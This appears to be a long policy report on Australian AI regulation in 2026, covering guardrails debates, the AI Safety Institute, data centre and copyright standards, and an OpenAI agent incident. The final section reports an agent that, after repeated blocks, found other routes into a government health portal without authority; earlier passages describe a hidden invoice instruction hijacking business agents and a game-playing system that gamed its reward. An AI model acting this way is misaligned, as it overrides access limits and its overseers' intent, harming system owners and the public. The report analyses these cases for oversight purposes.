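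But the Commission accepts that neutral rules are sometimes inadequate. Imported cars have to meet Australian design rules because general law would not do enough to protect people from design defects. Supporters of the guardrails can argue that the same is true of AI models, since one fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of people before any of them gets to court. The Commission also does not mention that the deepfake offence, its own example, does little about companies that sell the software.

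The Commission's complaint that the guardrails regulate "processes" rather than outcomes is partly right. A company could test a hiring tool, file the results and sell a biased product anyway. Critics answer that records of testing make it possible to enforce rules about outcomes. The Commission acknowledges this argument but says it is not true of all laws. That is a good reason to exempt some fields, but not hiring, where a rejected applicant has almost no other way to get evidence. The Commission also cites the TGA's rules as a reason that extra guardrails are unnecessary, but those rules themselves require evidence before a device goes on sale.

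The Commission is most persuasive on general-purpose models. It objected that the proposal could class everyday tools such as ChatGPT and Claude as inherently high-risk. Applying all ten guardrails to every general-purpose model, however small, would have put heavy duties on developers whose models posed little danger. The critics' best answer is that a model's wide use calls for more care, because no single deployer can test for dangers built into the model. Applying the guardrails only above a threshold could have met much of the Commission's objection. The duties the government proposed for frontier AI companies in November 2026 similarly focus on the most advanced models.

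Finally, the Commission argues that heavy regulation, or even the threat of it, discourages investment. It expects AI to raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over a decade. It estimates that a 2.3% gain would add about A$116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP), though it calls the size of the effect highly uncertain. As a warning, it cites research on the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. One study found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms, and another found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market.

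This evidence shows that a broad digital law can be expensive. It is weaker evidence of what the guardrails would have cost, because the European law covers nearly every business that handles personal data, whereas most Australian businesses using AI for low-risk tasks would have had few new duties. The Commission also notes that most of the studies measured short-term effects, which may have shrunk as firms adapted. Some of its business witnesses cared more about clarity than about avoiding regulation. MYOB asked about the proposal's timetable and who would be liable, and the medical cannabis company Montu said an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

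Business groups such as the Business Council of Australia mostly wanted to delay mandatory rules until the reviews were complete. Unions, digital rights groups and AI safety organisations mostly opposed delay. The Law Council supported the reviews but had reservations about pausing legislation. Dropping the guardrails gave businesses little certainty, because the government announced a different set of mandatory standards seven months after the National AI Plan.

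### How the European Union treats high-risk AI

The department modelled much of its proposal on the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European act lists high-risk uses, including tools for recruitment, credit scoring, university admission, life and health insurance, public benefits and emergency calls. It exempts some systems in these fields that perform only minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones. Hospital triage software would generally be high-risk, but a spam filter would not. General-purpose models have separate duties, and the strictest apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", not to every model with many uses. The act also bans some practices, including certain kinds of deceptive manipulation.

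The EU AI Act's bans and its first duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025. As passed, the act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the listed high-risk uses, and August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Timetables written before that proposal, including the one in the department's 2024 paper, may therefore give the wrong start dates for the high-risk duties.

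The Productivity Commission thought it important that Australia's rules fit with those overseas, because the country imports most of its AI, but it found no international consensus to follow. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, it calculated that places with broad AI laws produce about 35% of total GDP, while those with no AI-specific law produce 49%. But the Commission's table shows that most members, 23 of 38, have broad national laws, and 22 of those are in the European Union. GDP matters more to a company choosing its markets, but neither measure shows whether the laws work. Canada, the department's other main model, let its AI bill lapse before its 2025 election.

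### Public trust

The department and the Commission both wanted the public to trust AI, but they disagreed about how to build that trust. The department said in 2024 that low trust was slowing the adoption of AI, and cited a University of Queensland survey to show that people expect governments to keep AI safe. The Commission thought consistent and reliable regulation could build trust, but preferred to regulate through existing law.

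Australians seem to use AI about as much as people elsewhere but feel less positive about it. The Commission cites an Ipsos survey for Google of just over 21,000 adults in 21 countries, in which 49% of Australian respondents said they had used AI in the past year, compared with an average of 48%. Stanford University's AI Index placed Australia among the least optimistic countries, alongside the United States, Germany and Britain.

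These results are weak evidence for either side's policy. The Ipsos question measured use, and someone may use a chatbot every day without trusting it. Pessimism about AI could mean people want stricter rules, but it could also come from worries about jobs, which the guardrails would have done little to address. The privacy regulator's finding that most Australians want a right to know about automated decisions is more direct evidence, but it supports only one of the ten guardrails, the one on telling people about AI.

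### High-risk uses with few or no duties before deployment

Some of the uses the guardrails would probably have covered already had strong rules, and others have gained them since. The table shows what an organisation must do before using AI in each field, as of 6 December 2026. It excludes laws that apply only after harm has occurred, such as the ban on age discrimination.

| Use | Duty before deployment | What is still missing |
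|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing disease | Evidence of safety; usually registration with the TGA | Little, unless the product falls under an exclusion |
| Credit and insurance decisions | General risk controls for licensed firms | Approval of the model; a specific duty to test it for bias |
| Allocating and monitoring work | Safety risk management; consultation in many cases | A specific duty to test for discrimination; outside assessment |
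| Decisions by federal agencies | An impact assessment for new AI uses from 15 December 2026, under a policy | A duty in legislation; coverage of systems that are not AI |
| Ranking job applicants | General privacy duties | A duty to test for bias or to tell each applicant |
| Choosing tenants | General privacy duties | The same as for job applicants |
| Grading students or detecting cheating | General privacy duties where they apply; national guidance on generative AI in schools | A binding national duty to test accuracy across groups |
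| General-purpose models | Online safety rules for some services | A general duty to test for dangerous abilities |

Hiring and renting are the clearest gaps, because the harm can be serious and no specialist regulator checks the software. Education may be a similar gap. The department cited research suggesting that software for detecting AI-written essays can wrongly flag work by non-native English speakers, and a student falsely accused of cheating could lose a degree.

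Closing these gaps may not require an AI act. Parliament could amend discrimination law to require large employers, letting agents and universities to test any automated ranking or scoring system for bias and keep the results. The duty would cover spreadsheets as well as language models, so it would meet the Productivity Commission's preference for technology-neutral rules. A rejected job applicant's lawyer could also request the results. But these tests would not show whether a new general-purpose model could help a user break into a hospital's computers. Before release, only the developer or someone else with access to the model can test for that.

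## The AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and the division of work between ministers

The federal government set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for dangers such as the ability to break into a hospital's computers. It began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Six weeks later the government created the Office of AI to coordinate policy between departments. The Office does not test models, and neither body can issue orders to companies.

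### A branch of the industry department

The institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which answers to Tim Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. Under freedom of information law, the department later released the briefs it had given them. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) gives the budget as A$29.8 million over the four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year. It states that the institute "has no statutory powers", does not enforce the law and will not advise the public.

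When Ayres announced the institute in November 2025, he promised that it would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the National AI Plan described its job as supporting the regulators that ensure compliance, which is closer to what the institute became. It can give regulators evidence, but it cannot fine developers, demand their documents or stop them from releasing models.

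Kate Conroy, a philosopher, runs the institute. According to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*, she still leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech on 7 July, Charlton said that Paul Salmon would lead the institute's research on safety science, and that its team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute.

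The briefs describe four teams but give no staff total, and in June Ayres told a Senate hearing that the institute was still recruiting. If each employee cost A$200,000 a year including overheads, the institute's A$7.9 million budget would pay for fewer than 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

### From a test to a regulator's decision

Suppose a new model tells a user who says she is 15 how to hide an eating disorder from her parents. The institute's Emerging AI Risks team might notice the first reports. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team could then run several hundred test conversations to measure how often the model does this, and the AI Risk Advisory team would advise on how to reduce the risk. The AI Regulatory Engagement team would take the results to the eSafety Commissioner, whose codes already cover this material, and track the commissioner's response. The National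 AI Centre would turn the findings into guidance for businesses.

The commissioner would still have to decide whether to act, and would probably need more evidence, because the institute might have tested the model directly, while Australian teenagers use it through an app with its own filters. If the commissioner did nothing, the institute could record that but could not make the commissioner act.

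This process works less well when no regulator has power over the danger. If the tests showed that a model could break into hospital record systems, the institute could tell one of its technical partners, the Australian Signals Directorate, which is the government's cyber intelligence agency and could help hospitals defend themselves. But the medicines regulator could not act against a model that has no medical purpose, and the privacy commissioner would have little to investigate until someone used the model to steal records. The institute could only advise ministers of the gap in the law.

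The process also depends on the developer's cooperation from the start. The institute can test a released model much as a paying customer can, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. It also has to ask for the results of the developer's own tests. No Australian law requires developers to provide this access or these results.

Instead, the government has sought voluntary agreements. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, the two sides say they intend to hold technical exchanges on emerging capabilities and risks, including with the institute. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says it will share its findings and take part in joint safety evaluations. But the memorandum states that it is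 not intended to have legal effect, and it gives the institute no right to test a model before release. The institute says it works under memorandums with "frontier AI labs", so Anthropic is apparently not the only company with such an agreement.

Much of the Anthropic memorandum is about business, namely the company's possible expansion in Australia, the infrastructure that AI will need and the use of Anthropic's models in the public service. The department that wants Anthropic's test results is therefore also seeking its investment. The memorandum rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions and government purchasing, but a body outside the industry department would not have this conflict.

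The rules announced in November would make it compulsory to report breaches like OpenAI's at the health statistics portal. They would also require independent checks of frontier models and create a new regulator to oversee them, The Straits Times reported. Until parliament passes the rules, the institute has to rely on what companies choose to share.

### Testing and research so far

The department had planned to have in-house testing of frontier models ready by 30 April, about a month before the institute opened. In his July speech, Charlton said the institute had begun testing such models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or give the results.

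Australia also tests models jointly with other countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One exercise checked how AI works in different languages, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language. Another examined whether AI agents leak data or create risks of fraud and cyber attack.

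The institute is supporting an alignment project led by the science agency CSIRO with help from British partners. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. Charlton's simplest example of a failure dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points. The system learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets, which earned more points than any human player had scored, and it never finished the race. Anyone watching the game could see that fault, but a similar one is much harder to spot in a system that has worked alone for a day and produced thousands of lines of code. The project's researchers are studying how people can oversee and check capable systems at scale, and Charlton expected results later in 2026.

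The AI Safety Institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, have studied what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. For example, a supplier's agent might send a wholesaler's agent an invoice containing a hidden instruction to forward the wholesaler's customer list. The wholesaler's agent might obey, then pass the instruction on to a delivery company's agent. Each company could have tested its own agent carefully without finding the fault. Charlton compares the problem to gridlock, which can happen even when every driver follows the rules. Negligence law is hard to apply to such failures because it usually requires someone to have been careless, and there may be nobody who was careless or could see the whole network.

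Charlton said the two institutes were still developing a framework for understanding these risks. About two weeks later, Rowland and colleagues listed the project as finished. A framework can help researchers design tests, but it does not show how often the agents that Australian companies already use fail in these ways.

### Comparison with the British institute

The British institute was not set up as a regulator either. The UK government presented it as a way to understand advanced AI and so inform regulation. Ayres defended the Australian arrangement in the Senate by saying that the British and Canadian institutes also sit within government departments.

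Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the British institute's funding at A$120 million a year, against A$3.5 million for the Australian institute in 2025–26. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Australian institute was open for only the last month of that financial year. The rest of its four-year budget averages about A$8.8 million a year, so the British institute still has nearly 14 times as much.

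Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, adds that Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$50 million over five years. She also notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, so even the British budget is small compared with the industry's spending.

In April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the British institute gets early access to new models because of its funding. The British institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos, which she called a major threat to companies' cyber security, while Australia had not.

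Money is probably only part of the explanation. The British institute has had since 2023 to show developers that it is useful to them. According to the website hey.paris, it has tested more than 30 advanced models, and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers have good reason to give early access to testers who find faults their own staff missed. A small Australian institute may therefore gain more access by becoming very good at one kind of test than by trying to do everything the British one does.

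Partnerships can make up for some of the difference. Britain has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with Britain to share information and testing practices and do joint research. Charlton says there is a similar agreement with Canada. These partnerships should save the institute from inventing its own methods. But the overview does not mention access to unreleased models, which the institute would still have to negotiate with each developer.

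### The Office of AI

The Office of AI opened on 15 July 2026 in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Office of AI* identifies the office's main task as coordinating federal agencies to design and legislate the Australian Standards for AI. ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils ‘World-First’ AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres* describes a broader role that includes national security, education and jobs.

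The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026), dated 3 August, shows Fergus Hanson as head of the Office, with one assistant secretary, Peter Good. It gives no budget or staff numbers.

The government created the Office without legislation, so it has no legal power over companies. It also cannot overrule a minister. Its influence comes from working for the prime minister, who chairs the Cabinet. For example, the industry minister might want quick approvals for data centres while the energy minister worries about the electricity supply. The Office can get their departments to agree on the wording of a bill, or take the disagreement to the prime minister before it delays the bill.

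Albanese argued that the government had to move beyond an "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector" approach. A week earlier, Charlton had praised a similar-sounding approach, "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". The two statements are compatible if the Office coordinates policy design and each regulator continues to enforce the law in its own field. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, accused Albanese of wanting to create "more bureaucracy", according to The Nightly's *Albanese announces AI Office and national standards*. The Office had two senior officials in August, so it was not a large bureaucracy, but it could slow decisions if departments had to consult it and disputes were not settled any sooner.

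### The July 2026 consumer safety priorities

On 20 July, six ministers jointly named five AI consumer safety priorities and said who would lead each one.

| Priority | Lead minister | Progress by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Anika Wells, communications | Passed by Parliament on 25 November |
| Privacy reform | Michelle Rowland, attorney-general | Draft bill released on 31 August |
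| AI safety at work | Amanda Rishworth, employment | A priority for a forum of government, unions and employers |
| Surveillance pricing and AI shopping agents | Andrew Leigh, assistant minister for competition | Promise to examine options |
| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Michelle Rowland, attorney-general | Framework promised, with no date for a bill |

The other two ministers, Ayres and Charlton, are responsible for the AI Safety Institute but lead none of the five priorities. Charlton's speech helps to explain why. He divided AI safety into everyday harms, which existing regulators can deal with, and frontier risks, which governments may have to act on before the evidence is complete. All five priorities concern everyday harms. In July the government relied mainly on the institute to address frontier risks, and it did not propose binding safety duties for frontier AI companies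 until November.

Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the priorities were mostly old policies the government had neglected for months or years. The government had committed in 2024 to the duty of care and to consulting on further privacy reform, and the Robodebt royal commission had recommended a framework for automated decisions in July 2023. Fraser also found it hard to understand why consumer risks had become a priority when the Treasury had concluded only nine months earlier that consumer law was basically suited to AI.

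Fraser saw the same lack of direction in the government's decision to scrap an expert AI advisory body in February 2026, after spending 15 months and A$200,000 setting it up. He also thought the AI Safety Institute had too little money to do what the government expected of it, and that the role, resources and powers of the Office of AI were unclear.

The ministers said the five priorities would "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts". They did not claim the priorities were new, so the disagreement is over whether grouping them together helps. Two of the five have progressed since July, which weakens the complaint about delay. But work on both had begun well before the announcement, so their progress is poor evidence that the announcement accelerated anything. Fraser's criticism still applies to automated decisions, where there is no bill more than three years after the royal commission.

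The case for coordination is stronger where two priorities conflict, as the digital duty of care and privacy reform do over age checks. Wells leads the duty of care and Rowland leads privacy reform, so without an agreed approach, one regulator could press a company to check ages while another presses it to stop collecting the data it uses to do so. The Office of AI could help resolve this, but the ministers' statement does not mention it.

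Fraser wants the institute to have more money and independence, a clearer relationship with the Office, and stronger powers to hold developers and deployers accountable. Enforcement powers could make companies less willing to share their findings voluntarily, because admitting a fault to a body that can fine them is riskier than admitting it to an adviser. With those powers, the institute would therefore also need a legal right to demand test results.

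## The planned national standards for data centres, AI training and copyright

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, a mandatory framework for large data centres and for training AI models. Data centres house the computers that run online services, including AI. Developers train a model by having it process huge quantities of text, images or sound, much of it copyrighted. The Office of AI is coordinating work on a bill due in early 2027. Until Parliament passes it, data centres have no new duties and copyright law stays as it is.

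### The expectations of March 2026

The standards build on the Data Centre Expectations, which the government published on 23 March. W.Media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* (2026) lists five subjects, which are national interest, energy, water, workforce and innovation. The expectations apply to new or expanded "hyperscale" centres (the largest kind), large AI computing facilities and sites where several customers rent space, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres*.

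HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* explains that the expectations are not binding, but projects that meet them get priority in federal approvals. A company willing to wait longer for approval could therefore ignore them.

Australia has more than 250 data centres, which use about 2% of its grid electricity, according to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers*. That share could grow quickly. Pinsent Masons cites an estimate by the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, that the industry will attract A$85 billion to A$135 billion in investment over the next decade.

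### What a data centre would have to do

Albanese said that large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. A centre that draws a steady 80 megawatts uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year. To match that, a wind farm that averages 35% of its maximum output would need a capacity of about 230 megawatts.

The company could build a wind farm itself or underwrite one by signing a long contract to buy its power at an agreed price, which makes it easier for the developer to borrow. The supply has to be new, because buying an existing wind farm's output would leave less power for everyone else.

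Even if the centre matched its energy use with wind power over a year, on a windless night it would draw 80 megawatts from whatever was available, often coal or gas. Albanese therefore also wants companies to build "firming", such as batteries that supply power when wind and sun do not. The July announcement did not settle whether companies would have to match their use over a year or hour by hour. Hourly matching would do more for the grid but cost far more.

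Companies would also have to pay their full share of grid connection costs. Charging a data centre for a power line that serves nobody else is easy, but dividing the cost of shared equipment is harder. If a substation upgrade costs A$60 million and a data centre gets two-thirds of the new capacity, its share might be A$40 million. But if local homes would not have needed the upgrade for another ten years, there is a case for charging the centre nearly the full A$60 million.

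The standards would also make centres cut their power use when the grid needs it, according to the accompanying release from Albanese and colleagues. On a hot evening, our example centre might have to drop from 80 megawatts to 50. A centre that trains models can often do this, because a developer can save a training run and resume it later. A centre that runs a hospital's records system would need batteries or generators to keep the system running.

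Much of this depends on the rules of the National Electricity Market, which covers the eastern and southern states. The Commonwealth and the states oversee the market together, and an independent commission makes its detailed rules. Chris Bowen, the energy minister, has already proposed changing those rules, according to *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* (Hannam, 2026). A rule change doesn't need a new federal act, so it could take effect before the standards do. But it would not cover Western Australia or the Northern Territory, which are outside the market.

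Companies would have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure, such as a pipe from a recycling plant. They would also have to maximise energy efficiency, which can conflict with saving water because evaporative cooling generally uses less electricity but more water than sealed systems. A sensible standard would probably set different limits for a dry inland town and a coastal city with plenty of recycled water. State governments, their water utilities and some councils control the water supply.

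The federal government has the least control over where data centres are built. Albanese does not want them to compete with new housing for land, but most applications are decided under state planning law and by local councils. For example, Anthropic has reportedly agreed to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data centre hub in Queensland's Western Downs. When Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported the deal in September, the local council had not yet approved the hub.

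### What the states agreed to

Queensland and the Northern Territory objected to the energy rules because they want data centres to be able to use coal and gas. The Northern Territory called federal plans to prevent new gas-fuelled power stations an "overreach", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth.

National Cabinet agreed on 26 August to develop consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). The leaders also agreed that federal law would "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approvals. Their joint statement does not mention renewable energy.

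Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that the federal rules will not force Queensland or the Northern Territory to require renewable energy for data centres. Albanese said the agreement recognised that "all states aren't exactly the same". Dan Tehan, the opposition's energy spokesperson, said Albanese had "clearly been rolled", and the Greens thought the deal would allow more gas.

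The reasons for the concession were probably more political than legal. The Commonwealth could use its power over corporations to require a data centre company to fund renewables anywhere in the country, even if a state objected. But Queensland owns much of its electricity infrastructure and controls planning there, so it could make projects slow and difficult. Under the compromise, developers may choose the places with the weakest energy rules, which national standards were supposed to prevent.

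The prime minister's department, PM&C, then asked for public comments between 18 September and 9 October. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) proposed that large data centres make "a positive contribution to Australia’s energy transition", impose no net costs on consumers, consult local communities and support worker training. Critics quoted in Hannam's *Massive loophole* (2026) questioned whether the government still meant to power new centres with renewables. In October, International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) still described the plan as a net-generator rule. The dispute may last until the government releases a bill.

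The minimum size of data centre that the rules would cover is also unclear. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) reports proposed thresholds of 30 and 100 megawatts. But PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) invited comments on thresholds, so these figures could change. A single threshold would give companies a reason to build several centres just below it, unless the law counted neighbouring sites together.

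### Copying works to train a model

Under the Copyright Act 1968, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work or a substantial part of it, or let someone else do so. Developers copy works when they download them and prepare them for training. Doing this in Australia without permission generally infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Australia's "fair dealing" exceptions cover specific purposes, such as research or study, criticism, parody and reporting the news. A company training a commercial model would struggle to fit its copying within any of them. American law has a broader "fair use" exception, which courts apply case by case.

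In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission put forward a new fair dealing exception for text and data mining, as Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* recounts. Text and data mining means using software to copy and analyse large collections of material, including to train AI. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled the exception out in October 2025. The Attorney-General's Department said the exception would have let developers use creators' work "for free and without permission".

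The government began to examine paid licensing instead. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* says this was the first serious look at a collective licence for AI under the Copyright Act. The department also consulted on cheaper ways to enforce copyright. A photographer who has lost A$3,000 in licence fees, for example, would spend far more than that suing in the Federal Court.

### What "the artist's control" could mean

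In his July speech, Albanese said that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI "without the artist's control". He said this included control over the price, and added, "Anything less, is theft." Parliament could turn this promise into law in several ways, some of which would give artists much less control than others.

| Model | Can a creator refuse? | Who sets the price? |
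|---|---|---|
| Individual consent, as now | Yes; the developer has to ask first | The creator or publisher, by negotiation |
| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by staying out of the scheme | An organisation that negotiates for its members |
| Extended collective licence | Only by opting out | The same kind of organisation, for non-members too |
| Statutory licence | Usually not | Negotiation, or a tribunal if that fails |

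A statutory licence already lets Australian schools copy parts of books without the copyright owners' permission, as long as they pay through a collecting society. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* reported that the government was considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing for AI.

In September 2026 Senator David Pocock, an independent, tabled confidential consultation documents in the Senate. Information Age describes two options in them. Under the first, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material whose owners had not "digitally protected" it. The second, which resembles an extended collective licence, would let a collecting society sell access to works across its industry, including those by people who had never joined it. Under both, creators who objected would have to opt out.

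Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That is a fair description of the option based on a number of deals, because a company could use a novelist's book without asking or paying her if her publisher had no deal. It is less fair to the collective option, under which she could be paid even if she had never joined a society. Neither option fully meets the July promise, because a company could use the novelist's book unless she refused. If she did refuse, she could then try to negotiate her own price.

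Opting out is also difficult in practice. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy its pages. The novelist can add this file to her own site, but not to a bookshop's site or a site that hosts pirated copies. An opt-out would not affect models that companies have already trained on her work.

### Creators, technology companies and economists

Creators' groups want AI developers to ask permission and agree on a price before using their work. More than 7,000 people signed an open letter organised by the music rights body APRA AMCOS, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026). Not AI's to Take (2026), an industry campaign, says the creative and media sector is worth A$70.3 billion and has almost 600,000 workers. These figures don't measure how much of the sector's income AI threatens.

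Foreign rights holders have also objected. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups wrote to Albanese on 19 October to oppose reported plans to protect AI companies from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote on 2 November that the options under consideration would breach Australia's treaty obligations. The main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation. If selling training licences has become a normal way to earn money from a work, a compulsory licence is harder to defend under that test.

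IT Brief Australia lists deals that are evidence of such a market, including those between OpenAI and The Guardian, Google and the news agency AAP, and Canva and Getty Images. But these sellers have large catalogues. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, asks whether smaller creators would have any real bargaining power. A developer is unlikely to negotiate with a songwriter over 12 songs, so individual consent could leave her with full control and no income from AI. If a collecting society received A$10 million for 20 million songs and divided it equally among them, she would get A$6. Creators can reasonably prefer either outcome, which is a good argument for letting them choose before anyone uses their work.

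Technology companies see current law as a barrier to training in Australia. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI reportedly said that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training there until the copyright problem is solved. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pushed for a legal way to train in Australia before it lists on the stock exchange, and that AI companies have proposed a fund for creatives. Dean Ormston, head of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment that depends on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". He also said his organisation wanted training to happen in Australia if developers paid for licences.

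The Productivity Commission had become more cautious about copyright by its final report in December 2025. King (2026), one of its commissioners, argues in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* that the government should not rush to change the law. He thinks current law supports licensing deals that reward creators, and that exceptions would probably not give technology companies the certainty they want, because exceptions in other countries face so many legal challenges. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. A drawback of waiting is that developers will keep training elsewhere in the meantime.

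### Training overseas

The Copyright Act applies to copying in Australia. If a company downloads an Australian novel in Texas and trains a model on it there, American law governs that copying, even if Australians later pay to use the model. The novelist could sue in Australia if the model reproduced a substantial part of her book for users there, but most of its answers would not do so.

A copyright claim over AI training can depend on where the training happened. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over the training of its image generator, but dropped that part of the claim during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

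A strict Australian rule could therefore protect creators' work from AI training in Australia but earn them nothing from training abroad. A weak rule might attract data centres, but creators would lose rights they can use to negotiate payment. Under current law, Anthropic is expected to run its models at the Queensland site but not train them there.

Australia could instead regulate the sale of models. The European Union requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with its copyright law, and intends this to apply wherever they trained the model. An Australian version could require developers to license Australian works before selling a model in Australia. This rule would be hard to enforce unless developers had to disclose their training data, and some might leave Australia because its market is fairly small.

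### Control over buildings, not over most uses of AI

Albanese argued that Australia can set terms because AI needs land, energy and computing power, but that it must act quickly, before companies build. This is persuasive for energy and water, because a company that wants a site in Queensland cannot avoid Australian law by moving its head office, and conditions are much easier to impose before approval than afterwards.

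The government has less of this bargaining power over copyright, because it wants companies' investment and they can train their models in other countries. O'Leary's comments show that companies can set conditions too. King supports the national rules for data centres but warns that using them to try to solve every policy problem would deter investment.

The July standards would also do little about how people use AI. The hiring tool that ranked a 58-year-old applicant 90th could run in a data centre that met every energy and water rule and still rank older people lower. The centre's operator supplies the computers and usually does not know what its customers' software decides. The standards' narrow scope was partly deliberate. Albanese said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk, and King calls it "naïve" to try to cover all of AI's harms and benefits in a single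 set of laws. The announcement proposed no other duty to test such tools, though energy law is a poor way to prevent age discrimination.

The conditions for AI training might have covered more, since PM&C's consultation paper linked training in Australia to national security, safety, local research and support for creators. But these conditions would not bind a developer that trains a model in the United States and sells it to Australians. In November the government proposed separate safety duties for frontier AI companies.

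## The OpenAI Medicare incident and the proposed rules for frontier AI companies

The July 2026 standards dealt mainly with data centres and copyright. In November the government added a plan for the companies that build the most advanced models, after an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into the government's health statistics portal. The portal covers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, such as searching the web, opening pages and running programs.

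### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent met repeated blocks, tried other ways to get the information and entered the portal without authority on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the entry at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, so the two dates probably differ only because of time zones. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Before entering the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency.

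The agent read public and non-public files in the portal, including parts of its internal program files and settings, and wrote at least one small file to the server. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the data were aggregate health statistics and file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese said in September that there was no sign of a wider compromise of the network run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent also accessed three other systems.

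OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent tests and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

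Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, after telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the form of the notice were unacceptable. He set up a taskforce for a rapid review and referred it to parliament's joint select committee on AI, which later made its own proposals. OpenAI apologised in writing that month. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in early October and described new internal controls on agents.

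OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently did not record the incident for the first 54 days, then took another 29 to tell Australia. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, which OpenAI could have reduced only by watching its agents more closely as they worked. It also would not have shortened the government's own nine-day delay. A reporting duty works only if an office reads the reports, and in September OpenAI's notice went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

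### What existing law required

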